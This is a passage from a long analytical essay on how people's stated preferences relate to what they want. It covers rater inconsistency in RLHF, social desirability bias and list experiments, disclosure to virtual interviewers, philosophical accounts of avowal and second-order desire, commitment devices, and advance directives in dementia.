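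They worry that a shared bias would not average out. Suppose a soothing answer and a plain one are equally good, so that calm raters pick each half the time, but distressed raters pick the soothing one 73 percent of the time. If distressed raters supply 40 percent of the labels, the soothing answer will win 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 73, or about 59 percent of comparisons. Collecting a million more labels under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 50 percent.

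### Weak preferences are still preferences

Defenders of RLHF can reply that many judgements are stable. In the first dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, about 80 percent of people's ratings of near-identical items were less than 15 points apart. Many comparisons are also easy, as when one answer is correct and clear and the other is neither. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to be almost equal in value and to produce reversals, so their results don't measure how often people contradict themselves in ordinary life. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study, people's choices between homes stayed fairly consistent over a day or two.

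A preference that varies with context can also be informative. If a rater picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent as a gap of about 1.1 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable if she is responding to considerations that matter. A rater might prefer a brief answer when she imagines a user in a hurry and a detailed one when she imagines a student, and a model should learn something from both.

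This reply works less well if her answers depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer appeared on the left. A company can balance that out by showing each answer on the left half the time, but it can't average out the effect of a context that it never varies. If raters always compare answers side by side and a long answer looks more impressive next to a short one, the model will learn to favour length, even if users who see only one answer would rather have the short one.

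### Better ways to ask

The most direct remedy is to ask some questions again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the items, since repeating them all would be expensive. The repeats should probably not come too soon, because a rater who sees the same pair a minute later may still be influenced by her first decision. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to where they had started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. This return also suggests that people had some more lasting preference.

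Developers can also change the wording or format when they repeat a question. If a rater favours the same answer in a comparison and in separate ratings, the format is unlikely to be the reason for the preference. To find out whether raters understand "helpful" in the same way, developers would have to ask them what they took the word to mean.

Raters should also be able to say that they have no preference. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no middle, so raters had to favour one answer. Raters in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could decline to choose, and did so for 20 percent of comparisons. A forced choice would have recorded all of these as preferences. Developers can still train on "no preference" by counting it as half a win for each answer, which pulls the two answers' scores together. A tired rater may use the option to avoid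 thinking, so it works best alongside repeated items.

For harder questions, raters could state their criteria before they commit to an answer, as Wu suggests. A rater might decide how much accuracy, brevity and kindness matter for a medical question before comparing two replies. Slovic and his colleagues recommended something similar for surveys on the value of wetlands and clean air. They said survey designers should act as architects who help people build a defensible view, not as archaeologists who dig up an existing one. Views built this way may be more consistent, but the designers influence them by choosing which criteria to list. Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether their remedies lead to better chatbots.

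A personal assistant can use these methods more easily than an AI company can, because it keeps talking to the same person. It could ask the woman on Sunday how she would like to spend her evenings, ask again in different words on Wednesday, and make it easy for her to say she doesn't mind. If she picks reading both times, her preference probably doesn't depend on how the assistant phrased the question.

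## How do the listener and the setting change what people say they want?

A woman tells her friends that she reads in the evenings. If a doctor asked why she was tired, she might admit to watching videos until one in the morning, because the doctor can't help her without knowing. Anyone trying to learn from what she says has to consider whom she was talking to and how she thought her answer would be used.

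People tend to give answers that fit what others approve of. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) call this social desirability bias and define it as a systematic gap between a person's true attitude and the answer she gives when she expects someone to judge it by a social norm. They think people misreport because they fear practical consequences, such as losing welfare payments, or what others will think, or because the truth conflicts with how they like to see themselves. Concern for self-image can distort even an anonymous answer, sometimes without the person noticing.

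Researchers can measure the bias directly when they have a record of what each person did. In a study of businesses in Uganda that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 85 percent of tax evaders denied evading tax, while honest taxpayers seldom confessed to evasion. Careless answers would have produced false confessions as well as false denials. The pattern reverses for admired behaviour such as voting, where non-voters often say they voted but voters rarely say they didn't. But nobody keeps a record of whether the woman would rather read, so researchers who study wants usually need a less direct method.

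### Who might find out

Blair, Coppock and Moor (*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, 2020) argue that a sensitive question leads a person to misreport only if four conditions all hold. These conditions depend on what she believes, even if those beliefs are wrong.

| Condition | Talking to her friends | Talking to her assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She has in mind someone who might judge her | Her friends | Perhaps nobody, perhaps the company's staff |
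| She thinks they can learn or guess her answer | They hear it | Only if she thinks staff read the chats |
| She thinks they prefer a particular answer | "I read" | She may have no idea |
| She thinks a different answer would cost her something | Mild embarrassment | Probably nothing, unless she fears a leak |

The person who might judge her can also be herself, in which case promising to keep her answer secret will not help much.

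In 1987, the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived public pressure. The term is narrower than "social desirability bias", which also covers false claims about behaviour. Kuran argued that a widely disliked policy can look popular when its opponents pretend to support it, and that each person who pretends makes it harder for others to object.

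People may also keep quiet because they misjudge what others think. In 2020 the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Men who were told the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service than men who weren't.

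### A list experiment in numbers

A list experiment lets people admit to something without researchers knowing who admitted it. Suppose researchers want to know how many people on a survey platform have used AI to help complete a study. They give 1,000 people three harmless statements, such as "I recently started a study but didn't submit it", and ask only how many are true. They give another 1,000 people the same three statements plus "I have used AI to help complete a study", and ask the same question.

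If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second group's is 1.34, the researchers subtract:

1.34 − 1.20 = 0.14

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the extra statement should account for the difference in the groups' average answers, so the researchers estimate that it is true of 14 percent of people. If only 11 percent admit it when asked directly, the estimated bias is 3 percentage points. An answer of "2" doesn't reveal which two statements are true. Because an answer of "4" would reveal that all of them are, researchers choose harmless statements that are seldom all true of the same person.

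Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, ran a more elaborate version with workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used AI to help with a study. The list method gave 14.2 percent for another 1,996 workers, and the difference was not statistically significant. The list estimate had a wider plausible range (9.7 to 18.7 percent, against 8.7 to 14.3), even though it came from four times as many people, because the harmless statements add random variation to everyone's count.

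Researchers can get a more precise estimate by combining direct questions with list experiments, as *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) proposes. They count everyone who admits the behaviour when asked directly, then use lists to estimate how many of the others are hiding it. If 11 percent admit it and an estimated 4 percent of the remaining 89 percent are hiding it, the total is 11 + 0.04 × 89, or about 15 percent. This assumes that nobody falsely admits the behaviour.

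Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, all of whom used it at least weekly, and found that 68 percent had used it on a study at least once. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers said they used ChatGPT weekly. If those workers had behaved like the 408, at least 43 percent of the survey sample should have said yes, about three times what the lists suggested.

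We can't conclude that most of the others were lying. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each and used ChatGPT on only 1 percent of them. Someone who asked it one question two years ago could easily forget, and a list experiment can reduce embarrassment but can't help people remember. The researchers also used an AI model to decide which submissions counted as ChatGPT use, and with so many submissions, a few mistakes could make an honest worker look like an occasional user.

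Blair and colleagues compared list experiments from three decades with direct questions and found that the results typically differed by less than 10 percentage points. They found evidence that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments, but almost no evidence that people hide prejudice. A small average difference can still conceal a lot of misreporting, because the errors may cancel out if some people hide an opinion that others pretend to hold. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) simulated such cases and found that common methods of analysing lists gave biased results, especially when the groups misreported in opposite directions. Bursztyn and colleagues add that lists sometimes confuse people, or make a topic seem more sensitive by treating it so carefully.

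### Telling a machine

People tend to disclose more on private forms than to an interviewer. In one survey method, an interviewer asks the question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. The respondent knows that someone will read it later, but nobody in the room can react to it.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested whether a machine interviewer would have a similar effect. Participants talked to a human-looking figure on a screen, which asked about their lives and symptoms, nodded and offered sympathy. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the figure and others that a person in another room did. They separately varied whether a computer or a person really controlled it.

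On a questionnaire about fear of judgement, people who thought they were talking to a computer averaged 16.5, and those who thought a person was controlling it averaged 18.6. The computer group also scored slightly lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression, though this difference was borderline significant. Who was really in control had no detectable effect on either score, so the difference came from what people believed. The researchers analysed only 154 of the 239 people they recruited, partly because they excluded those who didn't believe what they were told about who was in control.

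These were questionnaires about how people felt, and someone can feel relaxed without revealing more. A journal article by Lucas and colleagues, also from 2014, gave evidence from observers. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people who thought they were talking only to a computer were more open.

But in three other experiments, people answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant, and Guy Laban and colleagues reported in 2021 that they disclosed more to the human overall. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) analysed the same experiments. The topics included money, work and relationships. Many people are happy to discuss these with a friendly stranger, so participants may have had little fear of judgement for the machines to remove.

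People may also put less effort into their answers when no human is listening. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), some interviewees felt less social pressure with an AI interviewer, but some gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to explain themselves to it. An assistant might therefore hear about the woman's late nights before her friends do, but she might tell it only "I watch videos" and tell a friend the whole story.

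People in 2014 also had little reason to think a computer could form an opinion of them. A current chatbot can comment on a user's excuses and point out contradictions between them, so the user may care more about what it appears to think of her.

### Records and memory

After a deployment, US service members fill in a health questionnaire that becomes part of their military record, and many fear that admitting to psychological symptoms will harm their careers. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study in which soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms when they filled in the questionnaire anonymously.

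Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues asked members of the Colorado National Guard about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on the official form, on an anonymous computer form and in a private conversation with a virtual interviewer. The 24 people they analysed reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. The researchers think the interviewer helped by building rapport, since the anonymous form also kept answers off the soldiers' records. But the interviewer worded the questions slightly differently and always asked them after the anonymous form, when the soldiers had already thought about them once. In a second, larger sample, the interviewer's advantage over the anonymous form was not statistically significant.

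A listener that remembers may get different answers from one that people meet only once. Gratch and colleagues cite research by Vardoulakis in which patients' answers became more flattering over repeated sessions with a virtual human, but less flattering with a text-based system. Perhaps patients began to treat the virtual human as an acquaintance whose opinion mattered. If the woman told the assistant on Monday that she was giving up late-night videos, she might not want to admit on Thursday that she had watched them until one. But she could also be more open with an assistant that already knows the background and hasn't criticised her for it.

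People can also reveal more to a chatbot than they would want others to read. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found such oversharing in an experiment where chatbots interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic. Some could revise their transcripts afterwards. Those with an AI editing tool disclosed less identifying information, and their data was no less useful for research.

### Answering to an AI assessor

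When a machine decides who gets a job, people have a reason to give the answers they think will get them hired. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. One of their experiments included a baseline group who were not assessed when they described how they approach tasks.

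| Who would assess the answers | Average analytical score, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.42 |
| A human | 5.60 |
| An AI | 5.85 |

People adjusted their answers for a human assessor too, but they adjusted them more than twice as much for an AI. The baseline is still a self-report, so it may not be accurate either.

The researchers traced the change to a common belief that AI values analysis over intuition. In another experiment, they asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human assessor. This reversal suggests that the effect depended on what people believed about the AI, rather than simply on being colder or more formal with machines.

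Goergen and colleagues estimated how this might affect hiring. They calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would pass when an AI assessed them but not when a human did. This probably overstates the effect of the assessor, because some people's scores would cross the cutoff just from answering twice. Telling people that an AI would assess them first but a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

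### Answering in order to teach

A person may also change her answers to influence what an AI learns. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers, some supposedly from people and some from an AI. The researchers told one group that their responses would train an AI they would face later.

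People who were told their choices would train an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than people who had heard nothing about training. In a second experiment, people rejected these offers about as often when only strangers would face the AI they trained as when they would face it themselves, so they weren't acting just for their own future benefit. Whether the offer came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference. Rejecting a $3 offer could cost participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5 percent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

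Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. The shift persisted when people played again after learning that their responses would no longer train an AI, and the researchers concluded that rejecting unfair offers had become a habit.

The participants may not have been trying to teach the AI anything. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) gives this view some support. Its participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later, and they rejected unfair offers even though they could have earned more by teaching it to accept low ones. People in the training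 groups of the 2023 experiments may also have felt watched, because they saw a picture of a webcam in every round. People who feel watched may behave more fairly whether or not an AI is learning from them.

Raters who compare chatbot answers for RLHF usually know that their verdicts will train a model, and this could change which answers they say they prefer. A rater might enjoy a flattering answer but mark it down because she doesn't want an AI to flatter millions of people. Her verdict would mislead a company that wants to know which answers people enjoy, but for learning how she thinks an AI should behave, it is better evidence than her enjoyment.

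Users can teach their own assistants in the same way. The woman might mark a video "not interested" even though she would gladly watch it, because she wants to stop seeing videos like it. Her click is a clear instruction, even though it is a false report of her interest.

### Is the private answer truer?

Where people fear punishment, what they say in private is usually better evidence of what they want than what they say in public. Someone may praise the president only because an informer lives next door. But fear is only one reason public and private answers differ, and private answers can be misleading too. A person alone with a questionnaire may still protect her self-image, or answer without thinking because nobody will ask her to explain.

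Comparing answers for truth also assumes that there is one true answer. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes this, and that the assumption fails for people who have no specific attitude. The assumption is reasonable when the question is whether someone evaded tax, but less so for many wants. The woman might tell a chatbot at midnight that she loves these videos, tell her friends the next day that she wants to be a reader, and mean it both times.

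Some philosophers have preferred what people say in public. In 1861 John Stuart Mill argued against the secret ballot. A vote gives the voter power over other people, he said, so they should be able to see and criticise how he uses it. Voting in public would make him choose something he could defend, rather than follow his own interest or a grudge. Mill accepted that secrecy was better where landlords or employers could punish people for their votes. The political theorist Jon Elster later wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that people who have to give public-spirited reasons, even insincerely, may end up acting more fairly.

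A person's public statements can express part of what she values. Suppose a manager feels more comfortable with applicants from his own background but argues at work for choosing on merit. An anonymous survey might record his comfort as his real preference. Yet he may think the feeling is a poor guide and be glad that his colleagues would object if he followed it. If so, the survey result is accurate about his feeling but leaves out what he thinks should guide his decisions. But if he would drop merit as soon as his colleagues stopped watching, his public statements mainly reflect what he thinks they expect.

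It would help to ask him privately whether he wants the scrutiny to end. A frightened citizen would presumably say yes, while someone who values being held to a standard might say no. His answer could be self-flattering, but it would still bear on why his public and private statements differ.

The woman's friends are no threat to her, and part of her reason for telling them she reads may be that she hopes it will become true. An assistant that heard both versions could ask her privately whether she would like help becoming the reader she describes to her friends.

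## When does saying "I want this" decide the matter instead of reporting it?

If the woman says she watched videos last night because she was tired, her assistant may have evidence that she is wrong, such as a record that autoplay was on. If she says "From tomorrow I'll read after dinner", no record of last night can show that she is wrong, because she has made a decision. Philosophers call such a statement an avowal, a first-person statement that commits the speaker to an attitude or a course of action.

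### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe distinguishes intentions from predictions by how the speaker would justify them. Suppose someone asks the woman why she says she'll read tonight. If she is predicting, she will give evidence, for example that her phone is being repaired. If she is stating an intention, she will say what is good about reading tonight, perhaps that she has nearly finished the novel.

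Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* adds that many writers have since applied the idea to beliefs and desires, whereas Anscombe was describing two ways of knowing what happens. The detective knows by watching, and the shopper knows because he is doing it on purpose.

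| | Explaining a past act | Declaring an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "I watched videos because I was tired" | "I'll read tonight" |
| What supports it | Evidence about last night | Reasons for reading |
| A good objection | "You'd slept until noon" | "You promised to phone your sister tonight" |
| If words and facts don't match | She should correct her explanation | She has usually failed to do what she meant to |

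Saying that you intend something doesn't by itself make it true. Anscombe imagines a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. His answer is easier to believe if he pumps water there every day than if someone hired him that morning. People can also be wrong about what they are intentionally doing. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, argues that this is possible because human action depends on outside conditions that may not be met. A cook may think she is making a soufflé when the oven is off, though she still has authority over what she is trying to make.

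### Answering by making up one's mind

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his 2001 book, Moran (2004) distinguishes two kinds of question a person can ask about herself. She answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering an intention she already had, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding.

People can often answer a deliberative question about themselves by thinking about something else. If someone asks a man whether he believes it will rain, he looks at the sky rather than studying his own behaviour. Moran calls the question about his belief "transparent" to the question about the weather, and he defines an avowal as an answer reached in this way. Many wants work similarly. When a friend asks the woman whether she wants to move to a quieter flat, she thinks about the noise, the rent and the journey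 to work. If she concludes that moving is worth it, she normally wants to move from then on. She needs no evidence about herself, and her friend can't settle the question for her by thinking about the same flat, because the friend's conclusion would only determine what the friend wants.

In this argument, her conclusion tells people what she wants only if her reasons determine what she wants. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, calls this capacity to determine our attitudes by reasoning "partial, fragile, and imperfect". The philosopher Jane Heal had objected that factors beyond our control form much of our minds. Moran agrees that people reach few of their attitudes by deliberating, but says he needs only the claim that they sometimes do.

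When the condition fails, a person can report an attitude but can't avow it. A patient in therapy might conclude from her dreams and outbursts that she feels betrayed by her dead father, even though she doesn't think he betrayed her. She knows about the feeling in much the same way her therapist does, and thinking about what her father did won't tell her whether she has it.

Some wants depend on reasons and others don't, a distinction Thomas Nagel drew in 1970. Someone who wants to change jobs will probably stop wanting to if she learns that the new job is worse, but a thirsty person stays thirsty when she learns that the water is unsafe. "I'm thirsty" is therefore a report. "I want to look at my phone" is usually a report too, while "I want to spend my evenings reading" may be a report or a decision.

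Parrott argues in *Expressing First-Person Authority* that when we take a person's word about her beliefs, desires and intentions, we are recognising that she has a special kind of agency over them, rather than deferring to her because she has better evidence. If that is right, showing that she is a poor observer of herself would not be enough to justify overruling her.

### Living up to what one says

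Moran focuses on how a person makes up her mind. McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, agrees that she has "maker's knowledge" of her attitudes, but focuses more on what she does afterwards. People rely on what others say about themselves, so they hold one another to it and learn to hold themselves to it. A man who says he has forgiven his brother is expected to answer his brother's calls. If he doesn't, he can start answering them, explain, apologise or take back what he said. He doesn't lose his authority over a single lapse, because he keeps it by repairing mismatches between what he says and what he does.

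de Bruin and Strijbos (2019), in *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, call it upward self-regulation when people change their actions to fit their words, and downward self-regulation when they change their words to fit their actions. The woman who tells her friends that she reads could do either. She could open the novel before they ask her about it, or she could admit that she mostly watches videos.

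McGeer and Moran would probably disagree about someone who repeatedly breaks her resolutions. If the woman has announced ten times that she will stop watching late-night videos and has started again after two days each time, McGeer's account suggests that her eleventh announcement has less authority. On Moran's account, she can still make up her mind, and her friends' doubts are about whether she will stick to her decision. I think both are partly right, since her friends can accept that she has decided to stop and still doubt that she will.

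### Wanting to have a want

People can also take sides among wants they didn't choose. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. Both may take the drug, so their behaviour could look identical.

The first addict has a second-order desire, meaning a desire about his desires. In a passage included in notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that some other animals appear to deliberate, but that forming second-order desires seems to be characteristic of humans. More precisely, the addict has a second-order volition, because he wants a particular desire to determine what he does. A doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire without the volition. She might want to crave the drug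 so that she understands her patients, but still not want to take it.

According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, Frankfurt accepted that someone can want something without being aware of it. A person can therefore be unaware of much that moves her and still take a position on the wants she does know about. If she considers one of those wants and approves of it, philosophers call this reflective endorsement.

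In 1975 Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should speak for the person, since it is only one more desire. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question. Frankfurt later answered that the series ends when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly and has no remaining conflict that would give her a reason to keep asking.

Wholehearted people can still endorse the wrong want. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn him in. Huck disapproves of his own loyalty because he has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society. If only the wants he endorsed counted as his own, his best motive would be excluded.

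### When a false story undermines a commitment

A person can be wrong about the past and still have the authority to make an avowal, because an avowal concerns what she stands for now. De Bruin and Strijbos imagine Josephine, a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. She says she chose the right-hand stockings for their knitting pattern, but their position was the real cause. Afterwards she remembers the pattern, keeps buying it and recommends it to friends. None of this makes her original explanation true, but de Bruin and Strijbos think that when she says a year later that she likes the pattern, she has earned the right to be believed.

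Choice blindness raises a problem for this conclusion. Some people who didn't notice that the faces had been swapped later chose the one they had first rejected. If following through is enough to make a preference authoritative, an experimenter could create one by sleight of hand. Defenders can reply that people often acquire tastes by accident, for example from a record that a previous tenant left behind. This reply seems right for faces and stockings. It is less convincing for a voter who supports a party because she thinks she agreed with its tax policy last week, when a researcher had altered her answer. Her support rests partly on an agreement that never happened, so she should reconsider when she finds out.

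A false belief about the past can weaken an ordinary resolution in the same way. Suppose the woman decides to read at night because she remembers sleeping better the year she read a lot, but she slept better that year because she had stopped working night shifts. She has still made a decision, but if she would drop it on learning the truth, a friend who knows should tell her rather than simply hold her to her word. If she also loves the novels, she may keep her resolution anyway.

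Mistaken explanations can also make resolutions harder to keep. De Bruin and Strijbos argue that people need a good understanding of what makes them act to live up to what they say. If the woman blames tiredness when the real cause is autoplay, she may take a nap after work and still watch videos until one in the morning. Repeated failures like this would eventually give others reason to doubt what she says about her evenings.

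Other people can help with this. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris (2016) accepts that people are routinely mistaken about what causes their behaviour, but denies that responsible agency requires accurate self-awareness. He argues that people manage to live by their values by explaining themselves to one another in conversation. A flatmate might point out that the woman always reaches for her phone after talking to her mother, and the two could work out what to do about it. Doris may underestimate people's self-knowledge, given how accurately they described their choices between homes in the experiments by Morris and colleagues. He may also overestimate how much conversation helps, since two friends who drink too much can easily persuade each other that they don't.

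### Do declarations change what people do?

Saying "I want this" can settle what someone intends without making her act on it. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people would be more likely to act on an intention if they turned it into an if-then plan, such as "If I've finished the washing-up, I'll pick up the novel". In a 1997 study, he and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. They asked half of the students to choose in advance when and where they would write it. About three quarters of these students wrote the report on time, compared with about a third of the others.

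Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 review of 94 tests found that people with a plan did better by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. A later review of 642 tests by Sheeran and colleagues found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome measured.

Large field experiments have found smaller effects:

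- Before a 2008 primary election in Pennsylvania, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers ran an experiment with about 287,000 voters. Asking people when and how they would get to the polls raised turnout by about 4 percentage points among those who answered the phone. Asking only whether they intended to vote had no reliable effect.
- In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported that employees were about 4 points more likely to get a flu vaccination if their reminder prompted them to write down a date and time.
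- In 2018 Mariana Carrera and colleagues reported an experiment with 877 gym members. Those who planned their visits for the next two weeks went no more often than those who recorded their past exercise instead.
- In 2020 René Kizilcec and colleagues reported on roughly 250,000 students taking online courses. Planning made students more active in the first few weeks, but no more likely to finish.

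Plans seem to help more with a single act, such as a vaccination, than with a habit like reading every evening.

Some people bind themselves more tightly. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines and more than 1,700 of its current and former customers. They offered a randomly chosen group an account that paid ordinary interest but locked their money until a date or savings total they had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28 percent opened one. After a year, average savings in the whole group offered the account, including people who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

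Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a similar contract. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave their money to charity. Only 11 percent of the smokers signed, but everyone who got the offer, signers or not, was on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test after a year. If the offer helped only people who signed, it got roughly three in ten of them to quit.

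Scott Halpern and colleagues tested deposits on a larger scale in 2015, with 2,538 Americans. Only 14 percent of people accepted a programme that required them to deposit $150 of their own money, while 90 percent accepted one that just paid them for quitting smoking. As a result, 16 percent of those offered plain rewards quit, compared with 10 percent of those offered the deposit programme. Among people who would have accepted either programme, the deposit worked better.

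Smokers who refused a deposit may still have wanted to quit. Some couldn't spare the money, and others probably thought they might fail. They may have been wise to refuse. When Anett John offered customers of another Philippine bank a savings plan with a penalty they chose themselves, 55 percent of those who signed up broke the plan and paid the penalty.

These contracts also work partly by changing incentives. A smoker who will lose a week's wages has a new reason not to smoke, whatever she thinks of her promise. The experiments therefore show that many people want help keeping their word and that some benefit from it, but they give little support to the idea that saying "I will" is binding in practice.

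### Weakness of will

A person can intend one thing and expect another. Anscombe discusses cases in which "I am not going to" expresses an intention while "I am going to" expresses a belief about the same act. The woman might sincerely say both about watching videos tonight. Her prediction that she will watch them doesn't cancel her intention not to, but she would be foolish to ignore that prediction.

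Moran accepts that people sometimes have to look at themselves as an outsider would. He agrees with Heal that someone asked to take on a difficult task may responsibly recall the last time she failed and wonder whether she can be trusted with it. The danger is that she will use her record as an excuse. Saying "I never keep these resolutions" is useful if it leads her to leave the phone in the kitchen, but evasive if she says it while picking the phone up.

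It can be hard to tell weakness from a change of mind. If she has a fever at nine o'clock and decides that videos would be easier, she has made a new decision, and it replaces the old one. If she picks up the phone while still thinking she ought to read, she has broken her resolution. The case is less clear if she suddenly finds it obvious that one video can't hurt. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that people make resolutions to withstand such changes of judgement, so giving in too readily is weak-willed even if she believes at that moment that she is right.

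### Coerced and borrowed commitments

A hostage who tells a camera that he wants to stay with his captors is thinking about what will happen if he says the wrong thing, not about whether he has reason to stay. His statement is therefore not an avowal in Moran's sense. Courts similarly refuse to enforce contracts signed under threat.

Social pressure is harder to judge because it can affect both what people say and what they want. A teenager who is afraid to disappoint her parents may tell them she wants to study medicine. She may also want to study it because she admires them and trusts their judgement, and many good commitments begin this way. It would help to know whether she can give reasons of her own and whether she could change her mind without being punished. Even if both are true, she may have learned her reasons from her parents, but nearly everyone has reasons they learned that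 way.

### Instructions to a later self

People can usually take back a statement of what they want, which makes it hard to bind themselves against a future state of mind. Some people with bipolar disorder want to do this through a self-binding directive, which asks for treatment during a future episode even if they refuse it at the time. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82 percent of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported such directives, most of them because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. They had been through episodes before and could change the directive after recovering from the next one.

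People with dementia can't do that. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted the same simple picture every day, and read mystery novels by skipping from page to page. She struck him as one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, while fully competent, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after becoming demented. He asked what doctors should do if she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

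Dworkin thought doctors had to follow the document to respect Margo's autonomy. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good. Margo may have felt that years of dementia would spoil the life she had tried to lead. In Dworkin's view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own convictions, and Margo can no longer form new convictions of this kind, so her earlier decision still stands. He allowed that doctors might have other grounds for treating her, but said that treating her would violate her autonomy.

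The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take each day as it comes and don't try to give their lives an overall shape. People also sign directives without knowing what dementia will be like, and may expect to be miserable but turn out to be content. A competent patient who had made this mistake could discover it and revoke the directive, but Margo can't. Dresser also questioned whether someone whose memory and personality had changed so much was still the same person in the sense needed for the old directive to apply to her. She thought doctors should give priority to Margo's current interests.

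Dworkin's argument is stronger if Margo's pleasure is just pleasure. Enjoying a sandwich doesn't revoke a considered decision, just as enjoying a video doesn't revoke the woman's resolution. Dresser's is stronger if part of an avowal's authority comes from the speaker being able to withdraw it. On that view, Margo's document lost some of its authority when she lost the ability to reconsider it, even though she never changed her mind.

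Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both had overlooked that many patients can still hold convictions. Someone in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's may be unable to plan her week but still care about being useful to others, and feel that she would be wrong to stop caring. If so, she has convictions that other people can help her act on. Jaworska's argument would give this patient's present wishes more weight than Dworkin allowed, but it would not help a patient who could no longer hold convictions.

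A Dutch case raised a similar problem, but it involved ending a patient's life rather than withholding treatment. In 2016 a doctor gave euthanasia to a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia on the basis of a written request. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her down when she moved during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may act on such a request when a patient can no longer confirm it. The woman had written that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, but by the time the doctor acted, she was no longer able to make that decision.

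## If wanting, choosing and enjoying come apart, which should count?

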